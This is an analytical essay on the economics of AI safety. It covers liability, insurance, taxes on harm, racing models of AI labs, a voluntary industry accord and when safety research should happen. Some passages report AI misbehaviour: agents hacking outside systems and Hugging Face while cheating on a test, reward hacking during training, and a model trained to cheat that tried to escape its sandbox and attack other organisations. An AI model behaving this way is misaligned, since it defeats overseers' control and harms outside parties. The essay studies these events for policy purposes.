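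Other harm is hard to trace. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point out that damage may be difficult to measure and to link to a particular developer or model, which weakens any later penalty. Residents of a back street, for instance, cannot tell which drivers a navigation app sent there. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI liability, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when developers keep the evidence about their design, training and safety choices private, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies. These are an advocate's claims, but robotaxis raise the same problem of evidence because outsiders cannot inspect their objectives.

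The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI systems quickly become more capable while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The report discusses this as a problem of when governments should act, but slow evidence also affects a developer's costs, since nobody can charge a company for harm that nobody has yet recognised. The report also notes that most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

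A developer's share of the harm also falls when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose the expected harm of 100 million comes from a 1 per cent chance of an accident that costs 10 billion, and spending on safety makes the accident less likely. A company worth 2.5 billion can lose no more than that, so it bears a quarter of the harm and spends 4 million on safety instead of 9 million, even if the courts work perfectly.

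Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if it can't pay for the harm it causes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that this is a main reason the leading AI companies underinvest in safety. For scale, it cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A robotaxi company can probably pay for any single crash, so this argument applies mainly to systems that could cause disaster-scale damage.

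Limited liability can also affect whether a company releases a product at all. In an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) analysed a developer whose penalty can never exceed its revenue. As an invented example, suppose a product would earn 50, is worth 50 to its users, and has a one in ten chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the product should stay off the market. But the developer has a one in ten chance of having to pay at most 50, an expected penalty of only 5, so it releases the product.

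### What makes developers pay

Developers have a reason to spend on safety even if nobody sues them, because they would still bear some of the cost of an accident. Passengers avoid a service they think is dangerous, recalls take engineers' time, and regulators can suspend or restrict a service. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

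Customers give a developer more reason to prevent harm to themselves than harm to strangers. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, people pay less for a product that they expect to harm them, which reduces the developer's revenue, but they do not pay less because it harms others. The price also does not fall if users fail to notice or resist the harm to themselves, for example because an app exploits their lack of self-control.

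A developer's share therefore varies from one kind of harm to another. Suppose a robotaxi company's cars cause expected harm of 100/(1 + s) from crashes and the same from blocking roads, where s is the amount the company spends on preventing that kind of harm. If it bears 81 per cent of the harm from crashes but only 4 per cent of the harm from blocked roads, it will spend 8 on preventing crashes and 1 on keeping roads clear. Crashes will then cause harm of about 11, and blocked roads 50.

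Waymo's record looks somewhat like this, with few crashes per mile but repeated complaints from emergency crews. That doesn't prove that incentives are the reason, since recognising what firefighters need at a chaotic scene may be harder than avoiding a collision, and no published figures show how Waymo divides its spending.

There is also some evidence of voluntary effort on safety. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. A company can damage its reputation by ignoring its published plan, but outsiders cannot learn from the plan how much the company spends on safety or whether that is enough.

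### Safety spending in a supply chain

Tsoy (2026) models the counterargument mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. Tsoy considers a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider loses nothing directly.

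The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies can pay for further training on their own data before they compete for customers. In the simplest case, an agency with an amount x of useful safety data has costs of

Ab / x + λx

Here b measures how much accidents cost the agency, A measures how sensitive its profit is to its costs, and λ is the price of data. The same calculation as in the worked model gives the best amount of data, x = √(Ab/λ).

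An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Those customers add to the agency's profit, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. With four agencies whose services score 0.5 for similarity on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical, the agencies choose about 41 per cent more safety data than the industry would choose for them. But if more agencies entered the market, each would invest less, because competition also shrinks their profits.

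They may still invest too little. Tsoy also calculates the investment that would maximise "market welfare", which is the industry's profit plus the customers' benefit from the service. The same four agencies invest about 6 per cent less than that amount, and investment exceeds it only when competition is more intense. Market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers.

The provider has less incentive to invest in safety than the agencies do, because its training makes the model safer for all of them but its fees recover only part of the gain. Suppose it captures half the gain through flat subscription fees, and the usefulness of its data grows with the square root of the amount. While the agencies are also investing, it will then supply a quarter as much data as would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies would gain as a group by paying it to supply more, but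 they don't because each negotiates its own fee. They make up the shortfall with their own data, so the model ends up equally safe but at a higher cost.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. Tsoy also assumes that no firm can use AI to drive its rivals out of business, whereas a race to release first might push firms the other way. More fundamentally, b includes only the accident costs that an agency bears through its reputation or penalties. If a chatbot harms a stranger and the agency never hears of it, that harm is not included in b. Competition can therefore make firms respond strongly to the costs they bear and still leave other costs out of their decisions.

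### Liability and shared liability

The most direct remedy is to make developers compensate their victims. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the company was careless. *Strict liability* removes that requirement, and the law already applies it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute wants the law to treat the most powerful AI systems the same way.

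Courts could also award more than the loss. If only one victim in four claims successfully, awarding that victim four times the loss would bring the developer's share back to 1. Chen and Hua find that for ordinary AI accidents, liability above the actual harm can increase welfare, even when it discourages some research and development. For extreme risks, however, full liability is impractical because the company could not cover even the actual losses. Chen and Hua conclude that liability cannot fully correct developers' incentives to research ways to reduce extreme risk, and that rules limiting the risk can work better.

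*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that strict liability could greatly increase what potential victims pay to insure themselves against injury. They would be worse off if the added cost exceeded what the improvement in safety was worth to them. This is a reason to check who ultimately pays for strict liability, but it doesn't justify leaving victims without a remedy.

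Friedman proposes addressing the judgment-proof problem by making the whole industry liable for catastrophes. If one leading AI company caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more. A formula would estimate each company's riskiness from factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. American states already use a similar arrangement when insurance companies fail.

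In the earlier example, the company worth 2.5 billion would lose everything, and its competitors would pay the remaining 7.5 billion. That helps the victims, but the first company still cannot lose more than 2.5 billion, so its calculation doesn't change. The plan works only if competitors put pressure on the company beforehand. Friedman expects them to monitor one another and agree on safety practices, perhaps with an exemption from competition law. They would have good reason to try, but would need access to a rival's laboratory to know whether it was being careful.

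The obvious objection is that companies will take more risks if their competitors pay for the consequences. Friedman would limit this by making competitors pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. He also points out, persuasively, that companies already face the same temptation, because victims now bear the losses a company can't cover. The size of the losses he has in mind is a more serious problem, since damage comparable to the cost of the pandemic could bankrupt the competitors as well.

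### Mandatory insurance

Governments could require developers to buy insurance against harm to others. An insurer that covered the whole 10 billion accident and knew how careful the developer was would charge about 100/(1 + s) million. The developer would then pay for the full expected harm in advance, so it would spend 9 million on safety even though it is worth only 2.5 billion. Guerreiro and colleagues include mandatory insurance among the measures that work better than damages when companies have limited liability.

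This depends on whether the insurer can judge the developer's precautions. If it charges every developer the same premium, a developer saves nothing by spending on safety, and its best choice in the model is to spend nothing. Insurers also have little experience of severe AI accidents to base prices on. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. If no insurer will sell the cover, requiring developers to have it amounts to a ban.

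Friedman suggests that AI companies could insure one another, as many large American law firms do, and offer more cover to members that adopt additional safety practices. The companies would probably understand the risks better than an ordinary insurer, but they would be judging competitors, which would create problems of access and trust.

### Taxes on harm

A tax on *realised* harm charges the developer after the damage has happened. It affects the developer much as liability does, except that the money goes to the government. Guerreiro and colleagues show that such a tax leads the developer to make the choices that are best for society as a whole if it can pay in full and agrees with society about the risks. The result no longer holds if limited liability caps what the developer pays, or if the developer and society disagree about the risks.

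Underestimating the harm has the same effect as bearing a smaller share of it. Suppose a developer has to pay for all the harm but believes that the expected harm is only 25/(1 + s), a quarter of the true figure. It will spend 4, just like a better-informed developer that bears a quarter of the harm. Raising the tax could correct this if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, but the regulator cannot observe what the managers believe.

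A tax on *expected* harm charges the developer in advance, using the regulator's estimate. This would succeed in the worked model, because a charge of 100/(1 + s) would lead the developer to spend 9 whatever it believed. But the regulator would have to know how much harm each level of spending prevents.

The model by Guerreiro and colleagues adds a decision that makes such a tax less effective. A developer can release a system to everybody at once, or test it on a limited number of people before deciding whether to release it fully. A larger test is more likely to reveal the risks but exposes more people to them. An optimistic developer will want to test on too many people. A tax on each user can reduce that number, but the same rate might lead a more cautious developer to test on too few. The regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs and has to choose one rate for all of them, so most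 tests will be the wrong size.

Asking developers what they believe would not help. The ideal tax would be higher for optimists, to offset their optimism, so every developer would have a reason to claim to be worried.

The 2023 version of the paper found that a tax on expected harm worked even under limited liability, because a developer could not afford the tax only when the system was too harmful to release. The 2026 version qualifies this, finding that the tax produces the right decision about full release but not about testing.

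### Required tests and minimum standards

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer direct control. When the risks are uncertain enough, the regulator limits how many people can use the system at first, then approves or withdraws it based on the results. In their model, this achieves the best outcome without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes. They compare this approach with official programmes for testing self-driving cars in the United States and Germany.

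The result assumes that the regulator's view of the risks is the right one to follow, and that withdrawing a system ends the harm. If a release cannot be reversed, a trial has no value, and the regulator can only allow the system or forbid it. Guerreiro and colleagues also warn that powerful companies may influence the rules in their own favour and that the cost of compliance could hold back innovation.

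A minimum standard does not rely on developers' incentives. In the worked model, a rule that every developer must spend 9 on safety produces a total cost of 19, whatever share of the harm developers bear. But if the regulator misjudges a system whose expected harm is only 25/(1 + s), the same rule raises the total from 9 to 11.5. Real standards usually have to specify something easier to check than effort, and technology can make that measure obsolete. Friedman's example is a rule that requires audits only for AI models above a certain size, which would not cover smaller models that became dangerous.

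In Tsoy's model, minimum standards for either the agencies or the provider never reduce the overall level of safety training, though standards that are too strict may lead agencies to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy contrasts the first result with an earlier model by other researchers in which weak regulation can backfire, so the result depends partly on the model's assumptions. It also depends on perfect enforcement.

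### When penalties discourage developers from looking

We have assumed so far that the developer knows how much harm to expect. In practice, the developer has to find out, and *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) shows that penalties can discourage it from doing so.

In their model, a company divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether the product is harmful. Suppose the product would earn 60, and the chance of completing it equals the share of resources the company puts into development. If the company spends a fifth of its resources investigating harm, its expected earnings fall from 60 to 48. In return, it has a one in five chance of discovering how harmful the product is, and any discovery becomes public.

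The regulator can impose a fine only if it has evidence of harm. If the regulator would allow the product without such evidence, looking for harm can only cost the company money, so the company doesn't look. If the regulator would ban any product whose risks were unknown, the company has a reason to produce evidence to avoid the ban. But if the fine for known harm takes all the profit, the company gains nothing by producing that evidence.

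To persuade companies to investigate, the regulator has to accept some wrong decisions about products that reach the market. It might threaten to ban products without proof of harm even when the expected harm is small, or limit its fines when the expected harm is large. Figueroa and colleagues would have regulators do most of the investigating in industries where they can do it cheaply and where diverting a company's resources does the most damage to innovation. Their analysis mainly concerns products that companies cannot easily change after discovering a harm, so it applies less well to a robotaxi, whose developer can investigate a fault and then correct it with a software update.

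They also give an example of competition for resources inside a company. OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, but the team did not receive them, and OpenAI later disbanded it. This shows that other uses took priority, but not that 20 per cent was the right amount.

### Safety knowledge as a public good

A developer that pays for every accident it causes may still spend too little on safety research, because other developers can use the results. Friedman makes this argument about tools that detect and constrain dangerous behaviour in AI systems. One company's use of such a tool doesn't reduce what is available to others, and once the tool is public, others may easily copy it. Economists call something with these two properties a *public good*.

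In the worked model, suppose four equally large developers together cause expected harm of 100/(1 + r), where r is their total spending on research that all of them can use. Each pays in full for its own accidents, which are a quarter of the total, so it weighs the cost of more research against the reduction in 25/(1 + r). It stops when r reaches 4. If one developer has already spent 4, the others add nothing. The total cost is then 24 instead of 19, the same as when a single developer pays for a quarter of the harm. With a hundred small developers, nobody would fund any research.

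The four developers could agree to spend 2.25 each, for a total of 9. Each developer's total cost, including its own accidents, would then be 4.75. But a developer that broke the agreement while the others kept it would save 2.25, and its accidents would cost only about 0.7 more.

Some safety knowledge is hard to copy. A robotaxi company can keep its software and training data secret, which gives it a stronger reason to pay for the work. But secrecy is expensive when several companies need the same knowledge. If each of the four developers does the research separately and keeps the results to itself, each spends 4. The harm is still 20, but together they have spent 16 on research, so harm and spending total 36. Customers may also reward a company for being safer than its rivals, which gives it another reason not to share what it has learned.

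Shared liability would give developers some reason to publish, because they would pay towards a competitor's catastrophe. It would not affect ordinary accidents, which the competitor could pay for itself. The government could also subsidise the research. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the provider could help when agencies fail to pay for training that benefits them all, and that a tax on the companies could cover part of the subsidy. The government would then have to decide which research to fund, often with less technical knowledge than the companies it was taxing.

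## What does competition between developers add?

Competition gives a developer a reason to hurry even if it pays for every accident it causes. Suppose two companies are about to launch rival products, and each would pay in full for any harm. Extra testing would cut a company's expected accident costs from 30 to 10 but delay its launch. If they launch together, each earns 50. If one launches first, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. (The figures are invented.)

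| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 50 − 10 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Company skips testing | 80 − 30 = 50 | 50 − 30 = 20 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns 10 more by skipping the tests. Both therefore skip them and earn 20 each, when they could have earned 40 each by testing. Ordinary liability doesn't help, because they already bear all the harm. A developer that bears only part of the harm, like the one in the earlier model of safety spending, has a second reason to skimp on safety.

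### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

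A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, ability decides the race and a team gains little by being careless.

In the simplest version, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But a team that would have won anyway, which happens one time in n, now has an extra probability ε of causing a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

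s = μ / (en)

or total safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra rivals reduce safety because each team is less likely to be the winner, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
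| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More information makes this race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins but has to cut its precautions if the second team is close behind.

More information and more teams do not always increase the risk. If enmity is low and capability matters little, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ at 10, the probability of disaster falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

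With enmity set to 1, the danger also comes entirely from wanting to win. The losing teams have already lost everything they care about, so a disaster caused by the winner does them no further harm. The model leaves out everyone who isn't in the race.

### An experiment with human players

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this outcome gradually, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked for such responses in a two-player game with people recruited online.

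Each player ran an imaginary company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone further won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied split it.

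Players who had chosen Unsafe and then won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

Even the 90 per cent version gave players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once. Leaving aside the small payments for each round, two players who always chose Safe would get 50 units each. In a nine-round race, a player who chose Unsafe once would beat an opponent who always chose Safe, but would face a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and so could expect 90 units. If both players chose Unsafe every time, each could expect only 5 units.

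Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected general attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how people played. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices seem to have been more common in the 10 per cent version, which the researchers added later, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference.

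They then explored what else might explain the choices. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the simpler versions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057) in an analysis planned in advance that allowed for some pairs being riskier overall than others.

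The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but this result was barely significant in one regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way.

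Every player in the experiment also had a rival, so it cannot show whether competition made people take more risks than they would have taken alone. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits. Their results suggest that competitors may copy each other's risk-taking, but a short online game is weak evidence about how companies with lawyers, regulators and reputations behave.

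They also simulated a population in which players copy whichever strategies earn the most. With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60 per cent, starting with Unsafe and then copying the opponent's last move did best, and at 90 per cent, starting with Safe and then copying did. A large enough risk to the players themselves can therefore make caution the better strategy even in a race, although the real participants played much the same at 60 and 90 per cent.

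### A model with both forces

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the contest and the externality together. Three AI laboratories pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

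Slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn before AI reaches its most dangerous stages, but it also means living longer with existing systems. When three labs compete, a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and finishing early improves a lab's chances. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three finish together.

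Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, a running total in which 0.12 corresponds to about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces this total by at least

N × [r + κπ(N − 1)/N]

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount later earnings. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The second term in the brackets is what a lab gains from the contest by arriving a month earlier. The N outside the brackets accounts for the externality. With three labs, each counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so it requires three times as large a reduction before it will wait.

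With Gan's figures, r is 0.25 per cent a month and competition adds 2.5 per cent, so a racing lab requires a reduction of 3 × 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. The table shows what happens when one or both forces are absent.

| Forces at work | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
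| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 11.8% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 5.8% |

The racing labs finish in 18 months. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab, they take 69 months.

The common rule maximises the labs' combined payoff, so Gan's "externality" covers only the harm one lab does to the others. It leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe and customers' gains from better AI. The rule that is best for the labs may therefore set a pace that is too fast or too slow for everyone else.

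### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability falls from 75 to 11.8 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the total reduction. If he removes the externality first, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for 39 per cent of the total. On average across the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the reduction.

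The order matters because the two forces multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard will accept three times as much hazard for the same chance of winning the prize. Removing either force also removes much of the other's effect, so it would be misleading to say that competition causes 91 per cent of the danger.

The number of labs also affects the risk in the model. Two labs would spend 11 per cent of their computing power on capability research and face a 53 per cent probability of catastrophe. Four would spend 95 per cent, the model's maximum, and face an 81 per cent probability.

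One cautious lab achieves relatively little on its own. If it cut its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals would slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three labs.

Publishing every capability finding immediately would remove both forces, because no lab could get ahead and all would work from the same findings. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave out some private research and also reach foreign rivals.

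### Where Gan's figures come from

The 75 per cent and the 18 months are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. He describes them as an illustrative scenario. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of competition in the model to match. The model's results are its estimates for other arrangements, such as the 69 months and 5.8 per cent under a common rule.

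Those results depend heavily on the assumed danger. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. The contest then accounts for 69 per cent of the reduction when Gan removes it before the externality, and 20 per cent when he removes it after. The average is 44 per cent, so the externality matters more.

If the risk is below about 11.8 per cent, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race, because the externality and the wish for earlier earnings alone push labs past 50 per cent, however strong the contest is. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, below this limit. He argues that the probability in his model should be higher than these estimates because the model assumes a takeoff at full speed.

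The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. In a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spend 50 per cent on research would do better either to almost stop or to go as fast as possible. Competition still matters, because if Gan keeps the contest as strong as in the 18-month case, the labs race at the 95 per cent limit.

It is also hard to imagine a common rule that cuts research to 0.06 per cent for more than five years. If the rule could delay the labs by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 47 per cent.

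### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of safeguards. Each company should monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties.

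Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit how much computing power a lab uses for capability research. A lab still gains as much by arriving early and takes into account only a third of the hazard.

The audits could lead labs to put more effort into safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The drop would be limited partly because the labs would also raise their spending on capability research, from 50 to 75 per cent. If the labs kept the same safety share but followed a common rule on research, the probability would be 4.1 per cent.

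Gan's model probably exaggerates how far labs would offset the extra safety work. A lab that uses 25 per cent of its computing power for safety and 75 per cent for capability research has none left for customers. Labs in the model can do this because it leaves out what they earn from customers during the race, but a real company would soon need that income.

Critics of the accord make a similar point about incentives without the mathematics. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that the accord does not change the companies' commercial reasons to keep testing more advanced capabilities. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can still define their own oversight.

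The accord's defenders could reply that even in Gan's model, a fall of 21 percentage points would be a large benefit. They could also say that the accord has a different purpose, since its first layer includes controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Gan's model does not include such incidents, and he accepts that it cannot show how well monitoring works.

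Some signatories present the accord as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called it a start that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called it only "a start". Under the accord's text, laws might later require the same steps. But Gan points out that making the four layers compulsory would still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

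On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for their board committees to meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can at least check whether the companies meet these dates.

Audits might also slow development indirectly, if companies postponed releases to fix the faults auditors found. Gan's model omits this effect. Such delays would work best if all auditors were equally strict, since a company with a stricter auditor would otherwise fall behind its rivals.

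### When competition rewards safety

At the signing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Safety is how trust is earned." If customers prefer products they trust, a company can win business by being careful. Tsoy's model of firms that lose customers after accidents, described earlier, relies on the same effect.

The outcome in the two-company example depends heavily on customers. Suppose they can tell which product has been tested, so a company that launches first without testing earns only 60, and the company that tests and launches second earns 40. If its rival tests, a company now gets 60 − 30 = 30 by skipping the tests and 40 by testing. If its rival skips the tests, it gets 40 − 10 = 30 by testing and 20 by skipping them. Each company therefore does better by testing, whatever the other does.

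Robotaxi companies provide some evidence for this view. After the dragging crash, Cruise lost its permits and later its funding, while Waymo continued to expand. Waymo's freeway ban may likewise send some of its airport passengers to competitors.

But regulators imposed the suspension and the ban, so these cases don't show that passengers would have punished either company without regulators stepping in. Uber's switch to a single operator, which let it test more cars, suggests that competition may weaken safety precautions, although the accident report does not say that Uber was trying to beat a particular rival.

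The record of AI companies is also mixed. OpenAI announced in September that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. That decision is hard to explain if companies care only about getting ahead. In the same week, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

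Customers can reward safety only if they can compare it. The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so a customer choosing between two AI models may be unable to tell which company's auditor found more problems, or whether either company fixed them.

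## Should safety research run alongside capability research?

Auditors can check whether a company uses existing safety methods, but somebody has to develop those methods first. Developers could do this before they make a system more capable, at the same time, or after they release it.

Four claims support doing safety research alongside capability research. Safety knowledge takes time to build, so if researchers leave it until last, companies will release systems without it. Fixes made after release can come too late or fail. Much safety research requires studying current systems, so researchers can't finish it all in advance. Markets also underfund safety research, so companies will probably do too little of it unless somebody pays or compels them to do more.

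### How long safety knowledge takes

Researchers have to notice a problem, find a way to measure it, try solutions and test them. Most of these steps depend on the one before, so doubling the staff doesn't halve the time. Mistakes can also take years to surface. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

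Anthropic's efforts against reward hacking are a recent example. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company noticed reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 only late in training, and has been building tools to detect bad behaviour during training since then. By spring 2026, more than a year after that model's release, staff were producing training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises) faster than they could check them. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

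### Repairs after release

Repairs can fail, as when Waymo's cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it. Some faults are also hard to repair because they come from early design choices. A software update can't add a backup sensor to a car built without one, for example. In a report for the US Department of Defense, Frola and Miller estimated that about 75 per cent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in development.

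But many repairs work, and some faults appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model trained for long tasks. When the model failed in ways the company's tests had not covered, OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access.

This approach suits a trial with few users and reversible harm, but it is much less suitable when the first failure could injure somebody or release stolen data that nobody can take back.

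### Why researchers need current systems

Harding and Kirk-Giannini divide safety research into non-empirical work, work to understand current systems, and work to prevent harm from them. Only the non-empirical work, such as listing possible harms or modelling how AI might develop, could be finished before the systems exist.

One experiment they describe, called "sandwiching", shows why. It tests whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than its supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good answers out of the model, and the expert judges the results. Researchers can't run the experiment on a given task until a model has reached that level of skill.

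Anthropic's research on its own incidents also needed a capable model. The company deliberately trained one on 80 real environments where a model could score well by cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating in training can lead to attacks on outsiders, though Anthropic doesn't think cheating was the only cause of the real incidents.

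Earlier, more theoretical work still had some value. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking, using imaginary cleaning robots as examples. Ten years later, AI agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test, so describing the problem early had not solved it. That may be because theory achieves little without real systems, or because companies did too little to follow it up.

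Testing current systems also does not fully show how they will behave. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release did not find misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed. It has since added a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution, which resembles those incidents more closely.

### Who pays for it

Safety knowledge is a public good, so each developer has a reason to wait for others to produce it. Even on a sensible schedule, underfunding may therefore lead to too little safety research. This supports subsidies or compulsory standards, but it does not show when the work should be done, since a government could subsidise either research in advance or repairs to released systems. The argument for doing safety research alongside capability research depends mainly on whether it is better to do the work early.

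### Comparing the schedules

Suppose a system needs four years of capability work and has a prototype good enough to study after two. Making it safe needs one year of work that can begin immediately and two years of work on the prototype. Once released, the system provides benefits of 10 a year. Until the safety work is complete, it also does preventable harm of 6 a year, or 12 in a more dangerous case. (The figures are invented.)

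| Schedule | Release | Years of preventable harm | Net benefit after seven years, if harm is 6 a year | Net benefit after seven years, if harm is 12 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | End of year 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In parallel | End of year 4 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Safety afterwards | End of year 4 | 3 | 12 | −6 |

Developers can't finish all the safety work before starting capability work, because two years of the safety work require a prototype. The table therefore uses the closest workable schedule, in which developers do the first year of safety work, spend two years building the prototype, pause for two years while researchers study it, and then spend two more years finishing the system.

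Parallel work does best because the safety research finishes by the time the system is ready for release. If studying the prototype took four years instead of two, the research would finish at the end of year 6. Releasing the system at the end of year 4 would then give a net benefit of 18 if the harm is 6 a year, but only 6 if the harm is 12 a year. Waiting for the research would give 10 in both cases. Developers should therefore wait in the more dangerous case, even though waiting delays some benefits.

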